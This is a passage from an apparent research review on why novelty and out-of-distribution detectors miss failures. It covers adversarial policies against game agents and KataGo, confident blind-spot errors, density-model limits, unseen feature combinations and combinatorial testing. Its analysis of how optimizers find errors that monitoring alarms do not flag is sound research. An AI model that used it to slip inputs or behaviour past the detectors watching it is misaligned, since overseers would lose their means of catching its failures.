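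These networks scored only between 58% and 82% on new pictures of the objects they had trained on, and ResNet18 scored 75%. Ten random pictures would contain at least one ResNet18 error about 94% of the time, so errors inside the ranges are expected. Their closeness to correctly classified pictures is more informative, but a network that is wrong a quarter of the time is bound to have many correctly classified pictures right next to misclassified ones. The error rate after random camera moves of the same size would show how much the search contributed.

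The errors also followed no clear pattern in the camera and light settings. Upside-down objects did not cause noticeably more errors, although people find them harder to recognise. The settings would therefore have been little use for triggering an alarm. An alarm based on the pixels might have worked better, because equally likely settings can still produce some pictures that are more unusual than others, such as an object lit only from behind.

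Madan and colleagues also searched for nearby errors in real photographs, using a model that generates new viewpoints. They found such errors for both ResNet18 and OpenAI's CLIP, but could not be sure that the generated views were inside the training distribution.

### Near-perfect accuracy on simple data

The other experiment avoids the accuracy problem. Every coordinate of a point was a random number between −10 and 10 for one class and between 20 and 40 for the other, so any single coordinate is enough to tell the classes apart. The networks classified over 99% of test points correctly, yet the search could reach an error from nearly every correctly classified point without leaving that class's range.

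The errors lay in a continuous region near the edge of the class. A misplaced boundary could produce such errors. With 100 coordinates, the average coordinate of a random point is almost always between −2 and 2 in the lower class and close to 30 in the upper class. A network that put its boundary at an average of 8 would pass every random test but misclassify a point whose coordinates were all 9.

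Such a point has the same density as any other in its class, so a density detector would miss it, but other novelty detectors might not. The average of its coordinates is more than 15 standard deviations from normal, so a detector that tracked averages would flag it. On the spheres, by contrast, symmetry rules out every detector based on the data alone. If the search instead pushed only one or two coordinates to the edge, the errors would look ordinary, because about 87% of random points have some coordinate within 1% of the end of its range.

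Retraining on the errors did not help. Madan and colleagues added 20,000 of them to 100,000 training points in 100 dimensions, and the search still found errors every time. They argue that the errors came from inside the distribution, so adding them only made the dataset slightly larger. This explanation seems incomplete, since the added points were all known mistakes rather than random draws. More likely, the decision boundary can go wrong in so many places that 20,000 corrections cover few of them.

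Much larger datasets did help in low dimensions. With 20 coordinates, the search began to fail once the training set was large enough. With 100 coordinates, this took almost 100 times as much data, and with 500, even 10 million points were not enough. The initial weights also mattered. The search failed on one 20-dimensional network, and when the team retrained that network from the same initial weights on new data, the search succeeded only 8% of the time. When they kept the original data but changed the initial weights, it succeeded 99% of the time. A detector built only from the original data would give an input the same score for the original network as for those retrained from different weights, even if one network got that input right and another got it wrong.

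### Opponents in simulated games

Game-playing agents give some evidence on the other side. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) attacked simulated robots that had learned by self-play, practicing against earlier versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. An adversary trained to beat this particular runner won 86% of the time by lying on the ground in a contorted pose, while the runner fell over without being touched. When the team hid the adversary's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of its games.

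Gleave and colleagues recorded the attacked network's activations during games against a normal opponent and fitted a probability model to them. The adversary produced less likely activations than any other opponent they tried, so a detector that monitored activations would probably have flagged it.

The alarm would also have sounded when nothing was wrong. An opponent that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely as the adversary's, but random and motionless opponents won less than 1% of the time in the runner game and in sumo wrestling. In the humanoid version of sumo, even normal opponents other than the one used to fit the model looked as unusual as random ones. Novelty accompanied the failures but was not enough to cause them, so an alarm strict enough to catch the adversary might have stopped many harmless games.

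Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A new adversary then beat the retrained runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original, by lying down where the runner would trip over it.

### Go positions that beat superhuman programs

In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a connected group is captured when it has no empty points next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary against KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although amateurs can beat the adversary. It lures KataGo into building a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. A person who had played for a few months could often find a move that saves the ring. KataGo's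 estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

KataGo also learns by self-play, which can produce rings, so these are very probably in-support failures. But in the discussion of the forum post *Go has been un-solved*, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that large, vulnerable rings arise naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. His best guess was that the network counts liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This works when a group branches like a tree, but in a ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Training has few chances to correct this error because such rings are so rare.

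Since rings are so rare, an alarm that recognised them could catch every one at a very low false-alarm rate, but someone would have to know to look for them. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's activations on a ring position and on a copy in which one changed stone broke the ring. The activations stayed fairly similar through layer 25 of about 40, then differed sharply in a few parts of layer 26. An alarm that used early layers would probably score both positions alike, while one that used later layers might not. Wang and colleagues did not compare these differences with the normal variation across games, so their result does not give a catch rate.

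A detector for unfamiliar inputs might also flag the adversary's games simply because the adversary plays badly, which would make the warning less useful. The adversary makes poor moves from the opening onward, and a public version of it earned a novice's rank. Any beginner's games would presumably look just as unusual compared with KataGo's self-play.

From December 2022, KataGo's training included a small share of games that started from ring positions, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary stopped winning, but it began winning again after further training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) report that it beat the strongest network of December 2023 in 65% of games when the network examined 4,096 positions per move. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, gives a win rate of 27% when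 the network examined 65,536 positions. Another ring attack beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games, also at 65,536 positions.

Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, in which 18% of the defender's training games were against the latest adversary. Every adversary used rings, so rings became common in training. The final defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries, but the ninth still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A separately trained adversary, which also used rings, won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. People find the variants about equally easy to defend against, but what the network learned from one variant did not transfer well to the next. An alarm trained on these games would no longer flag a ring as novel in itself, so it could detect the new attacks only from finer differences.

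The flaw also appears in a different type of network from KataGo's. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, and a ring attack beat it in 78% of games.

One of their attacks, which needs no ring, won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 positions per move. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, expecting to capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, blocks the recapture. Wu, commenting on *Beyond the Board*, pointed out that the same shape comes up reasonably often in real games. It is normally harmless there because the moves came in a different order and the rule does not apply. The network's predictions for these positions did not change when Wu changed the superko rule. Of the known Go attacks, this one is probably the most likely to get past a novelty alarm, because the shape is familiar and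 only the history of the game makes it dangerous. It is also easier to fix with more search, because the trap is only two or three moves deep.

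## Confident errors that novelty scores do not mark

KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed above 99% until shortly before it lost its ring of stones. Researchers call a confident mistake like this an *unknown unknown*. In a *known unknown*, the model's low confidence gives a warning. The difference matters because people often review only the cases where the model is unsure. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* (2021), someone checks a photo only if the model is unsure whether it shows a cat.

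A *blind spot* is a region of inputs on which a model is confident but wrong. An alarm based on low confidence will miss these errors, and a novelty alarm will catch them only if the inputs look unlike the training data.

### Paying people to find confident mistakes

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, in *Beat the Machine* (2011), studied classifiers that keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech or adult content. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains hate speech, so random checks are an inefficient way to find the hateful pages that a classifier wrongly passes. If a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones, a reviewer must read about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed, and will also see about 1,000 harmless pages that it flagged.

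The team instead offered workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, a bonus of up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The bonus grew with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, so the workers were in effect optimizers searching for blind spots. Trusted judges checked the true labels. In an early version, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find. The team then split the task and asked separately for offensive pages that had passed as harmless.

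The classifier was wrong on 27% of the pages that workers submitted for hate speech and just over 25% of those they submitted for adult content. When reviewers checked random pages, taking equal numbers from each confidence band, they found error rates of 9% for hate speech and 16% for adult content. This comparison favors the workers, because they could see the classifier's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page. The severity of the errors is more informative than their frequency. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, while most errors from the random checks were near misses.

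Attenberg and colleagues also trained a new model on the workers' finds alone, to tell the missed offensive pages from the wrongly flagged harmless ones. It did well on finds it had not seen, which suggests that the errors formed coherent groups, and the researchers concluded that the errors were not simply outliers. But they ran no novelty detector and did not compare the pages with the training data, so a whole group of errors could still have been new to the classifier. Hate speech against dwarves, one real example, may well have been new to it.

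### A bandit algorithm and the white dog

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automated the search for confident errors. Its example is a classifier trained on photos of black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may learn to use only colour. It will then label a white dog a cat with high confidence.

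Their method treats the classifier as a black box and needs no access to its training data. The user picks a class $c$ for which false positives are costly, such as "cat", and the method searches the inputs that the classifier confidently assigned to that class. An *oracle*, typically a person, can reveal the true label of any input at some cost. Each query earns

$$u(x) = \mathbb{1}[\text{true label of } x \neq c] \;-\; \gamma\cdot\text{cost}(x),$$

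where the first term is 1 for an unknown unknown and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ sets how much the cost matters.

The method first partitions the inputs into groups with similar features and similar confidence, each with a short description. If blind spots are coherent, some groups should contain many more errors than others. A *bandit algorithm* then decides which group to query next. (The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, whose payouts a gambler can learn only by playing.) It queries one input from each group, and after that picks the group $i$ with the highest value of

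$$\bar u_t(i) + b_t(i).$$

The first term is the average payoff from the group so far. The second is larger for groups with few queries, so the algorithm keeps exploring them. Each query removes an input from its group and changes what remains, so the algorithm gives less weight to a group's older results after querying that group again.

In the main image experiment, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a classifier on photos of black dogs and of cats that were not black. The bandit algorithm could query 20% of the photos that the classifier confidently classified as cats. It made many queries in groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and few in a group of white cats. The partitions also concentrated the errors in fewer groups than random partitions with the same group sizes did. Across four datasets of images and text, the entropy of the errors' distribution over groups was 32–37% lower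 than with the random partitions.

Two of the rival strategies were simple novelty detectors. One queried the inputs with the greatest average distance from the training data, and the other queried those farthest from their nearest training example. Both did worse than the bandit algorithm, even though it did not use the training data. This suggests that novelty was a poor guide to confident errors, but the test was weak because the detectors used plain distances between lists of image patches and fixed all their queries in advance, while the bandit algorithm learned from each answer.

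Lakkaraju and colleagues describe unknown unknowns as "collective outliers" relative to the training data, and say they typically arise from a mismatch between that data and the cases the model is later used on. All their experiments created such a mismatch, either by removing some kinds of example from the training set or by training on electronics reviews and testing on book reviews. The white dog is therefore not an in-support failure, although the training data included both white fur and dogs' faces, and a better detector might have flagged it.

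A small change to the example would make it an in-support failure. Suppose one training photo in 10,000 showed a white dog. A classifier that used only colour would still get 99.99% of the training photos right, so training might well produce it, and it would make the same confident mistake. A detector could flag white dogs for being rare, but it might also have to flag every other equally rare kind of photo.

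Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, list other causes besides mismatch, including a classifier that is too simple to express the right rule. If two classes need a curved boundary, a straight one will misclassify some points no matter how often those points appear in training.

Bansal and Weld also found that a bandit policy tends to return near-copies of the same error. In their version of the cat-and-dog task, the first five errors it found were mostly tabby cats near a cage. This happens because a new error earns the same reward whether or not it resembles earlier ones. They proposed a reward for how well the known errors cover the range of expected inputs:

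$$U = \sum_{x} c_x \cdot \max_{s \in S}\, \mathrm{sim}(x,s),$$

where $S$ is the set of errors found, $c_x$ is the classifier's confidence on input $x$, and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity. A second tabby by a cage adds almost nothing to $U$. An algorithm built for this reward scored 24–46% higher on it than the bandit algorithm, which had been built for a different one. Diversity helps someone who wants to map a model's weaknesses. An optimizer that only wants a high score has no need of it, since one blind spot that it can return to is enough.

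### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that an alarm should be judged by whether it catches inputs outside the model scope, the ones that the model gets wrong. A perfect error detector has to change whenever the model changes, while a perfect novelty detector depends only on the training distribution. The two disagree in two of the four possible cases:

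| | The model is right | The model is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar input** | No alarm, and no need for one | No alarm, and the error gets through |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A false alarm, which discards a good answer | The alarm catches the error |

Their examples come from CIFAR-10. The network misclassified an unaltered photo of a frog, which belongs in the top right of the table. It correctly labelled a photo of a cat brightened to the highest level they tried, which belongs in the bottom left. The line between the rows is unclear. At a milder level of brightening, the network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, and the definition does not settle whether those photos are still familiar.

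Guérin and colleagues measured what share of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would miss. They could simulate this detector because they knew which images they had added from outside. In most of the tests where these images showed classes that the network had never learned, the detector missed more than 7% of the errors. It missed larger shares when they altered the test images with blur, brightness changes, pixelation or adversarial attacks.

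The 7% figure depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Suppose a network misclassifies 6.3% of familiar images and every image of a new class. If half of all images show new classes, a perfect novelty detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 1% do, it catches about 14%, because most errors are on familiar images. If an optimizer picks only familiar images, the detector catches none of the errors.

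The choice of target, errors or unfamiliar images, also changes which detector looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six real detectors across 54 combinations of network and unfamiliar images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws the smallest box around the network's features for the training data and flags anything outside it. It caught the largest share of errors, but its share did not stand out when the target was unfamiliar images. Another technique, ReAct, clips the highest feature values before computing a score, and it helped most clearly when the target was errors. For every detector except Outside-the-Box, the team used the threshold that worked best on the test, which an engineer would not know in advance.

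Their network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and a detector that treats those 127 images as normal learns to accept some errors. When they fitted Outside-the-Box only to correctly classified training images, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no loss of precision.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, note that standard novelty tests reward a detector for accepting a familiar input that the classifier gets wrong. They tested how well many scores catch errors on familiar images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. The classifier's plain softmax confidence did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) likewise found that none of the more advanced scores consistently beat softmax confidence, and that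 better novelty detection did not necessarily mean better detection of errors on familiar inputs. Softmax confidence is still little help with blind spots. It does well on average because the classifier is less confident when it makes most of its errors, but it misses the errors made with high confidence.

### Features that a classifier has no reason to learn

A detector can also miss unfamiliar inputs if the network it guards never learned to represent what is new about them. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It was about 95% accurate on those classes, but its features barely separated dogs from the training images. Detecting fur or a face is enough to tell a cat from a truck or an airplane. Dogs have both, and learning what distinguishes them from cats doesn't help the network in training. Any label the network gives a dog is wrong, and a detector that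 relies on its features will usually fail to flag the image.

This is a different failure from the misclassified frog. Dogs lie outside the training distribution and are familiar only in this network's features, so a detector built on another network could probably pick them out.

To see how common the problem is, Li, Lu and colleagues tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, on three sets of new images. For each combination of network and image set, they trained an "oracle", this time a simple classifier that had seen labelled examples of both the familiar and the new features, an advantage a real detector never has. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not fully separate the two, and they call the remaining error irreducible, meaning that no feature-based method can remove it. That claim is a little too strong, because the oracle was linear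 and used only one layer of the network. A detector that used a curved boundary or several layers might do better.

The usual remedies have drawbacks. Training a network to be uncertain on a collection of outlier images improved the detection of most new classes, but reduced accuracy on altered images of known classes by over 10%. Another remedy is to add an "anything else" class. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. It then recognised bottles and cans as new because they resemble cups, but it failed to recognise hamsters or mice as new. Ensembles and Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about which model is right, which shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited photos of airplanes, cats and trucks, this uncertainty would disappear even though dogs would still be new to the model.

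The same problem appears in text. A language model was 96.3% accurate at judging whether one sentence follows from another. But it was so confident on two other datasets that its confidence scores failed to flag as new over 92% of the examples in one and over 95% in the other. The thresholds were set to pass 95% of familiar examples, so flagging examples at random would have worked about as well. However, one of the datasets, SNLI, has the same task and the same possible answers, so the model probably got many of the unflagged examples right.

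### Why a perfect density model is not enough

A density detector does not depend on a classifier's features, and one might hope that a perfect model of the training distribution would settle which inputs are anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, show that it does not. Their argument starts from the principle that the answer should not depend on how we write the input down. A photograph is no stranger in one file format than in another, as long as both contain the same information. But density does depend on this. If $z = f(x)$ is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

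$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p_X(x)}{|f'(x)|}.$$

Where $f$ spreads points apart, the density falls, and where it squeezes them together, the density rises.

Suppose a factory makes cubic boxes with edges of up to one metre, and the edge length $x$ has density $p(x) = 2x$. A box with an edge of 0.9 m has nine times the density of one with an edge of 0.1 m. If we instead record each box by its volume, $z = x^3$, we divide the density by the derivative, $3x^2$. This gives $2x/(3x^2) = 2/(3x)$, so the small box has nine times the density of the large one. If we record the area of one face, $z = x^2$, every box has the same density.

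| Measurement | Density, 0.9 m box | Density, 0.1 m box | Boxes that a 5% alarm flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge, $x$ | 1.8 | 0.2 | Edges under 0.22 m |
| Face area, $x^2$ | 1 | 1 | No basis for choosing |
| Volume, $x^3$ | 0.74 | 6.7 | Edges over 0.97 m |

The boxes are the same in every row, and the density model is exact in each. An alarm for the 5% of boxes with the lowest density under the model flags the smallest boxes in one row and the largest in another.

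Le Lan and Dinh prove that this works for almost any distribution and any ranking. Choose a score $s(x)$ that is continuous and stays above some positive number. In one dimension, use the new coordinate

$$f(x) = \int_0^x \frac{p(t)}{s(t)}\,dt .$$

Its derivative is $p(x)/s(x)$, so the new density is $p(x)$ divided by this, which is $s(x)$. With more dimensions, changing only one coordinate in this way is enough. The typicality test, which flags inputs whose density is unusually high or low, has the same weakness, because every point passes it in coordinates that make the density uniform.

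A second proof shows that, in two or more dimensions, requiring the data to follow a standard shape, such as a bell curve, is not enough to determine the coordinates. The proof first changes coordinates so that the data are uniform, then rotates a small disc containing two chosen points by half a turn, with the rotation fading to nothing at the disc's edge. This swaps the two points and keeps the data uniform. Undoing the first change restores the original distribution, but the two points have swapped densities.

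Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that nobody chooses such contrived coordinates in practice, but pixel values and network features were not chosen to make density reflect how unusual an input is either. The proof does not affect detectors that flag only points outside the support, because an invertible change of coordinates cannot move a point into or out of it, though these detectors miss every failure inside the support. The formula does not apply directly to text, which is discrete, but similar choices arise over how to split text into units.

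Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios. Changing coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. Using the ratio still requires an explicit guess about where anomalies come from, which here means guessing what the optimizer will choose.

A more accurate density model can be a worse detector. In a simple example, Li, Lu and colleagues draw familiar inputs from a bell curve centred on 0 and new ones from a bell curve centred on 2, both with a spread of 1. A perfect model of the familiar inputs flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model that wrongly centres them far to the left flags only high values, and its AUROC approaches 0.92. The wrong model does better because it treats values as more unusual the farther right they are, and the new inputs lie to the right of the familiar ones.

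### Where detectors do well

Novelty detection can work well when inputs change drastically but much less well when they look familiar. *RankOOD* (2025) reports FPR@95 for networks trained on CIFAR-10, where lower is better and guessing gives 95%. A multi-layer Mahalanobis detector scored 1.3% on handwritten digits but 91.9% on CIFAR-100, which contains similar small photographs of other things. The gap was smaller for softmax confidence, which averaged 31.7% on four very different sets of images and 48.2% on two similar ones.

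Even drastic changes do not guarantee good results. The same multi-layer detector scored 74.3% on house numbers, although Lee and colleagues had reported catching 96.4% of them with a similar method, presumably because the networks and tuning differed.

Li, Lu and colleagues agree that larger models with more varied training data detect novelty better, because they learn more of the features that distinguish new inputs. But progress on similar-looking images is slow. With the largest model tested, a version of DINOv2 trained on internet-scale data, the oracle still fell more than 5 points short of perfect separation between ImageNet and a closely related set of new classes, and the best practical detector fell further short.

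A stronger model can also change which detector works best. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) compared detectors built on models that link images with text. Replacing only the underlying model changed the best detector in 7 of 13 settings. An engineer who upgrades the model may therefore have to choose the detector again, and will have little to base the choice on without examples of the novel inputs.

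Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose scoring novelty and likely error separately. Their system accepts an output only if the input passes a novelty threshold and the classifier's confidence passes a second one. This catches more kinds of failure than a single threshold, but a confident error on a familiar input still passes both. Using a novelty score alongside softmax confidence helped notably when the new images were very different from the training data, but only marginally when they were similar. Improving one score can also harm the other. Training a network on images with patches pasted in from other images made it better at detecting handwritten digits as new, but made its confidence a less reliable guide to its errors on familiar images.

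## New combinations of familiar features

The white dog that a colour-based classifier mistakes for a cat is a *new combination*: an input whose features each appeared in training but never together. For two features $X$ and $Y$, Mahon, Shah and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics*, write the condition as

$$p(X=x)>0,\qquad p(Y=y)>0,\qquad p(X=x,\;Y=y)=0 .$$

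*Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models* (Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh, 2025) defines a new combination of any number of features as one that is missing from the training set, although each of its values appears in at least one training example.

The probabilities in both definitions are frequencies in the training data. A combination can be missing from that data because the process behind it never produces the combination, which is then outside the support. A combination can also be missing because it is rare and was not sampled, in which case a failure on it is an in-support failure.

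Mahon and colleagues give the example of a purple giraffe. Suppose one training picture in 50 shows something purple and one in 100 shows a giraffe. A model that has learned the joint distribution gives a purple giraffe a probability close to zero, so a density detector built on it will flag the picture. A model that treats colour and animal as independent multiplies the two frequencies and gets one in 5,000. A detector built on that model will flag the picture only if its threshold is so high that it also flags many ordinary pictures.

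Whether the alarm *should* sound depends on the network it guards. A network that represents colour and shape separately can handle the purple giraffe, and one that has mixed them together may not. Mahon and colleagues tested seven image-encoding methods that were meant to keep features separate. They removed every image with a particular shape and size from the training data, then had a classifier name the shape and size of the missing objects from the network's encoding. On one set of simple 3D scenes, the classifiers had named both correctly at least 89% of the time when the test images were a random sample. On the missing combinations the best managed 30%, and on two other sets of images none got above 3%. (All these figures are adjusted so that guessing scores zero.)

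The classifier may be partly at fault, because its training data also lacked the missing combination and it could have learned that the combination does not occur. A simpler classifier, less able to learn such a rule, usually did no better. The networks were small, and Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues cite studies in which image generators did learn to combine features in new ways when the data were varied enough or the training was long enough.

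### Counting combinations

Suppose each input has 30 independent yes-or-no features, each present half the time, and the training set has a million inputs. The training set contains at most 0.093% of the $2^{30}$ (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs. But there are only 1,740 combinations of two features (435 pairs, each with four possible settings), and each appears about 250,000 times.

The table shows what happens if a detector flags any input that contains an unseen combination of a given size.

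| Features checked together | Possible combinations | Average appearances of each in training | Ordinary new inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,740 | 250,000 | Practically none |
| 3 | 32,480 | 125,000 | Practically none |
| 15 | 5.1 trillion | 31 | Fewer than 1 in 100,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 trillion | 15 | Nearly all |
| 30 | 1.07 billion | 0.001 | Over 99.9% |

The jump between 15 and 16 comes from the number of combinations in a single input. Any one combination of 16 features has about a one in 4 million chance of being absent from the training set, but each input contains 145 million of them, so about 34 will be absent. No setting of this detector is useful, because it flags either nothing or nearly everything.

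The same arithmetic limits which failures can survive training. A failure that depends on six of these features would occur about 15,600 times in a million inputs, so there would be many chances to correct it during training. A failure that had never occurred would probably depend on 20 or more features, and a detector that checks combinations of that size also flags every ordinary input.

Real features are often rare, which helps the detector. If each of the 30 features is present in only 1% of inputs, any two of them occur together about 100 times in a million inputs. On average, a given three occur together about once, and 37% of triples never occur. A detector that flags unseen triples would flag roughly 0.13% of ordinary inputs, which is a tolerable false-alarm rate.

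Real features are also correlated, so some combinations of even common features can be missing from the training data. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) lists four settings of three on-off switches: all off, and each of the three ways to have exactly two on. These four include every setting of every pair. If a training set contained only them, a detector that checked only pairs would find nothing new when all three switches were on, so it would miss any failure that required all three to be on.

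### How many factors trigger software failures

Software testers have long had the same problem of too many combinations to test. In *combinatorial testing*, they choose a set of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ factors appears at least once. With ten yes-or-no factors, 13 tests can cover every combination of three factors, while testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024. The method finds every failure if no failure depends on more than $t$ factors at once, so testers need to know how many factors real failures involve.

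In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA system for scientific data and counted the conditions needed to trigger each failure. If a microwave oven failed only when the power was on "High" and the time was 20 minutes, that failure would have two conditions. They compared the results with earlier counts for recalled medical devices, a web browser and a web server. The 2010 guide adds network-security products and TCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance program with deliberately planted errors. The table gives the percentage of failures that needed no more than the stated number of conditions.

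| System | 1 factor | 2 factors | 3 factors | 4 factors | 5 factors | 6 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | | |
| NASA system | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | | |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | |
| TCAS | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | |
| Browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |

Testing every pair would therefore have missed between 3% and 47% of the failures, depending on the system. No failure needed more than six factors. Slides from SBA Research (2019) report the same result for several later systems, and NIST's *Combinatorial testing*, a web page updated in June 2025, reports no exception since.

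Only 109 of the 342 medical recalls gave enough detail to count the conditions, and all the counts outside TCAS cover only failures that somebody noticed. The 2010 guide suggests that testing and use remove the simple failures first, leaving those that need more factors. If so, an optimizer run on a well-tested system would be searching among the remaining failures. The data only partly fit this explanation. Among products already in use, network-security products had few single-factor failures, but medical devices had many.

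The limit of six probably does not carry over to neural networks. The guide tentatively attributes the pattern to programs branching on simple conditions. In 7,685 branching statements from aircraft software, 74% tested a single variable and 94% tested at most two. A neural network has no such list of conditions, and its units typically add up contributions from many inputs. For example, the network with the ellipsoidal boundary between two spheres made its errors because of a weighted sum over 500 coordinates. Failures might still involve few factors if we count features that people would name, such as white fur, but that has to be measured. *TestifAI* (2026), which tests image networks under several disturbances at once, describes the low number of factors as an assumption of combinatorial testing and says that predicting behavior under larger combinations is still the challenge. In slides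 for the US nuclear regulator, Kuhn, Kacker and Raunak list empirical studies as planned work.

The method of counting combinations transfers more easily than the limit. *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, by Lanus, Freeman and colleagues, proposes comparing two datasets by the combinations they cover. Kuhn writes in *Measurements to Improve AI/ML Training Data Sets* that this comparison can indicate that a model trained on the first dataset may not work well on the second, and show which examples to add before retraining. But someone must choose the features and, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes, divide any continuous feature into a finite set of values. The number of values affects how many combinations count as new. If brightness is split into two levels, few will, but most will if it is split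 into a thousand.

### Two detectors that look at parts

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, built a detector that examines an object's parts and then their arrangement. A language model first lists the visible parts of each known class, such as the body and handle of a basket. CLIP, a model that links images with text, helps locate each part in the picture, and the detector blurs everything else. The *component shift score* is

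$$\mathrm{CSS}(x)=\max_y\; P(y\mid x)\cdot\frac{1}{|\mathcal{P}_y|}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_y}P(p\mid x_{yp}),$$

where $\mathcal{P}_y$ is the list of parts for class $y$ and $x_{yp}$ is the picture with everything except part $p$ blurred. The first factor is the probability of the class given the whole picture, and the second is the average probability that each part is what it should be. A bucket may resemble a basket overall, but its body has the wrong texture, which lowers the second factor.

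A cup with its handle on the inside could pass this test, since both parts look normal. The *compositional consistency score* therefore compares the arrangement with that in training pictures. The detector takes a few small patches from each part and pairs them with the most similar patches in a reference picture. It then looks for a single shift, rotation, stretch or skew that brings all the pairs into line, and keeps the reference picture that leaves the smallest misalignment. If $K$ is the set of pairs, $d_{ij}$ the distance left between patches $i$ and $j$, and $\mathrm{sim}(i,j)$ the similarity of their features, then

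$$\mathrm{CCS}(x)=\max_y\;\frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{(i,j)\in K}e^{-d_{ij}^2}\;\mathrm{sim}(i,j).$$

The alarm sounds when a weighted sum of the two scores is low.

Liu and colleagues tested the detector on two kinds of new combination. In the first test, they asked an image generator for objects with a part in an impossible position. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the detector caught 54% of these pictures, compared with 45% for the best of 14 rival methods. A standard confidence score for CLIP caught under 5%, no better than flagging pictures at random. The second test used real photographs of classes that have similar parts in different arrangements. The detector caught 33% of these, and the best rival caught 25%. The generated pictures may have been easier partly because of their style, since the rival that caught 45% of them uses no information about parts and caught only 11% of the real photographs.

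Its largest gain came on a different task, recognising bird species that were absent from training, where it caught 77% and its rivals all caught less than 30%. In a separate test on birds, using one part cut the share of missed species from 73% to 19%, and using four parts cut it only to 16%. Most of the benefit in that test apparently came from looking more closely at one part, probably the head, and little came from how the parts fit together.

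The detector needs the names of the classes, a list of parts for each, and a set of reference pictures amounting to 1% of the training data. Clusters of similar image regions can replace the language model's list of parts, but the detector then missed about 10 percentage points more of the new birds. It also processes only 1.5 pictures per second, compared with 89 for the plain CLIP score.

Dai, Chen and Yu (2026), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis*, examine which objects appear together in a picture. Their network divides the picture's features among six "slots", which compete to account for different regions, and gives each slot the label of a known class. The detector then counts the labels, for example four slots for "dog" and two for "cat", and checks whether any training picture produced the same counts. It sorts pictures into three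 groups (a single label, a mixture found in training, and a mixture never found in training) and scores each group with a different formula.

An unseen mixture alone does not get a picture flagged. The score for pictures with unseen mixtures is the confidence of the most confident slot, so two familiar objects that had never appeared together would probably pass if the network recognised either of them clearly. This leniency is reasonable because six slots and 200 classes allow about 96 billion possible tallies, far more than any training set could cover. Only 54.9% of ordinary test pictures had a mixture found in training, and some of the others must have had a single label or a new mixture. Among pictures of plants and animals from unfamiliar classes, 67.9% had a new mixture.

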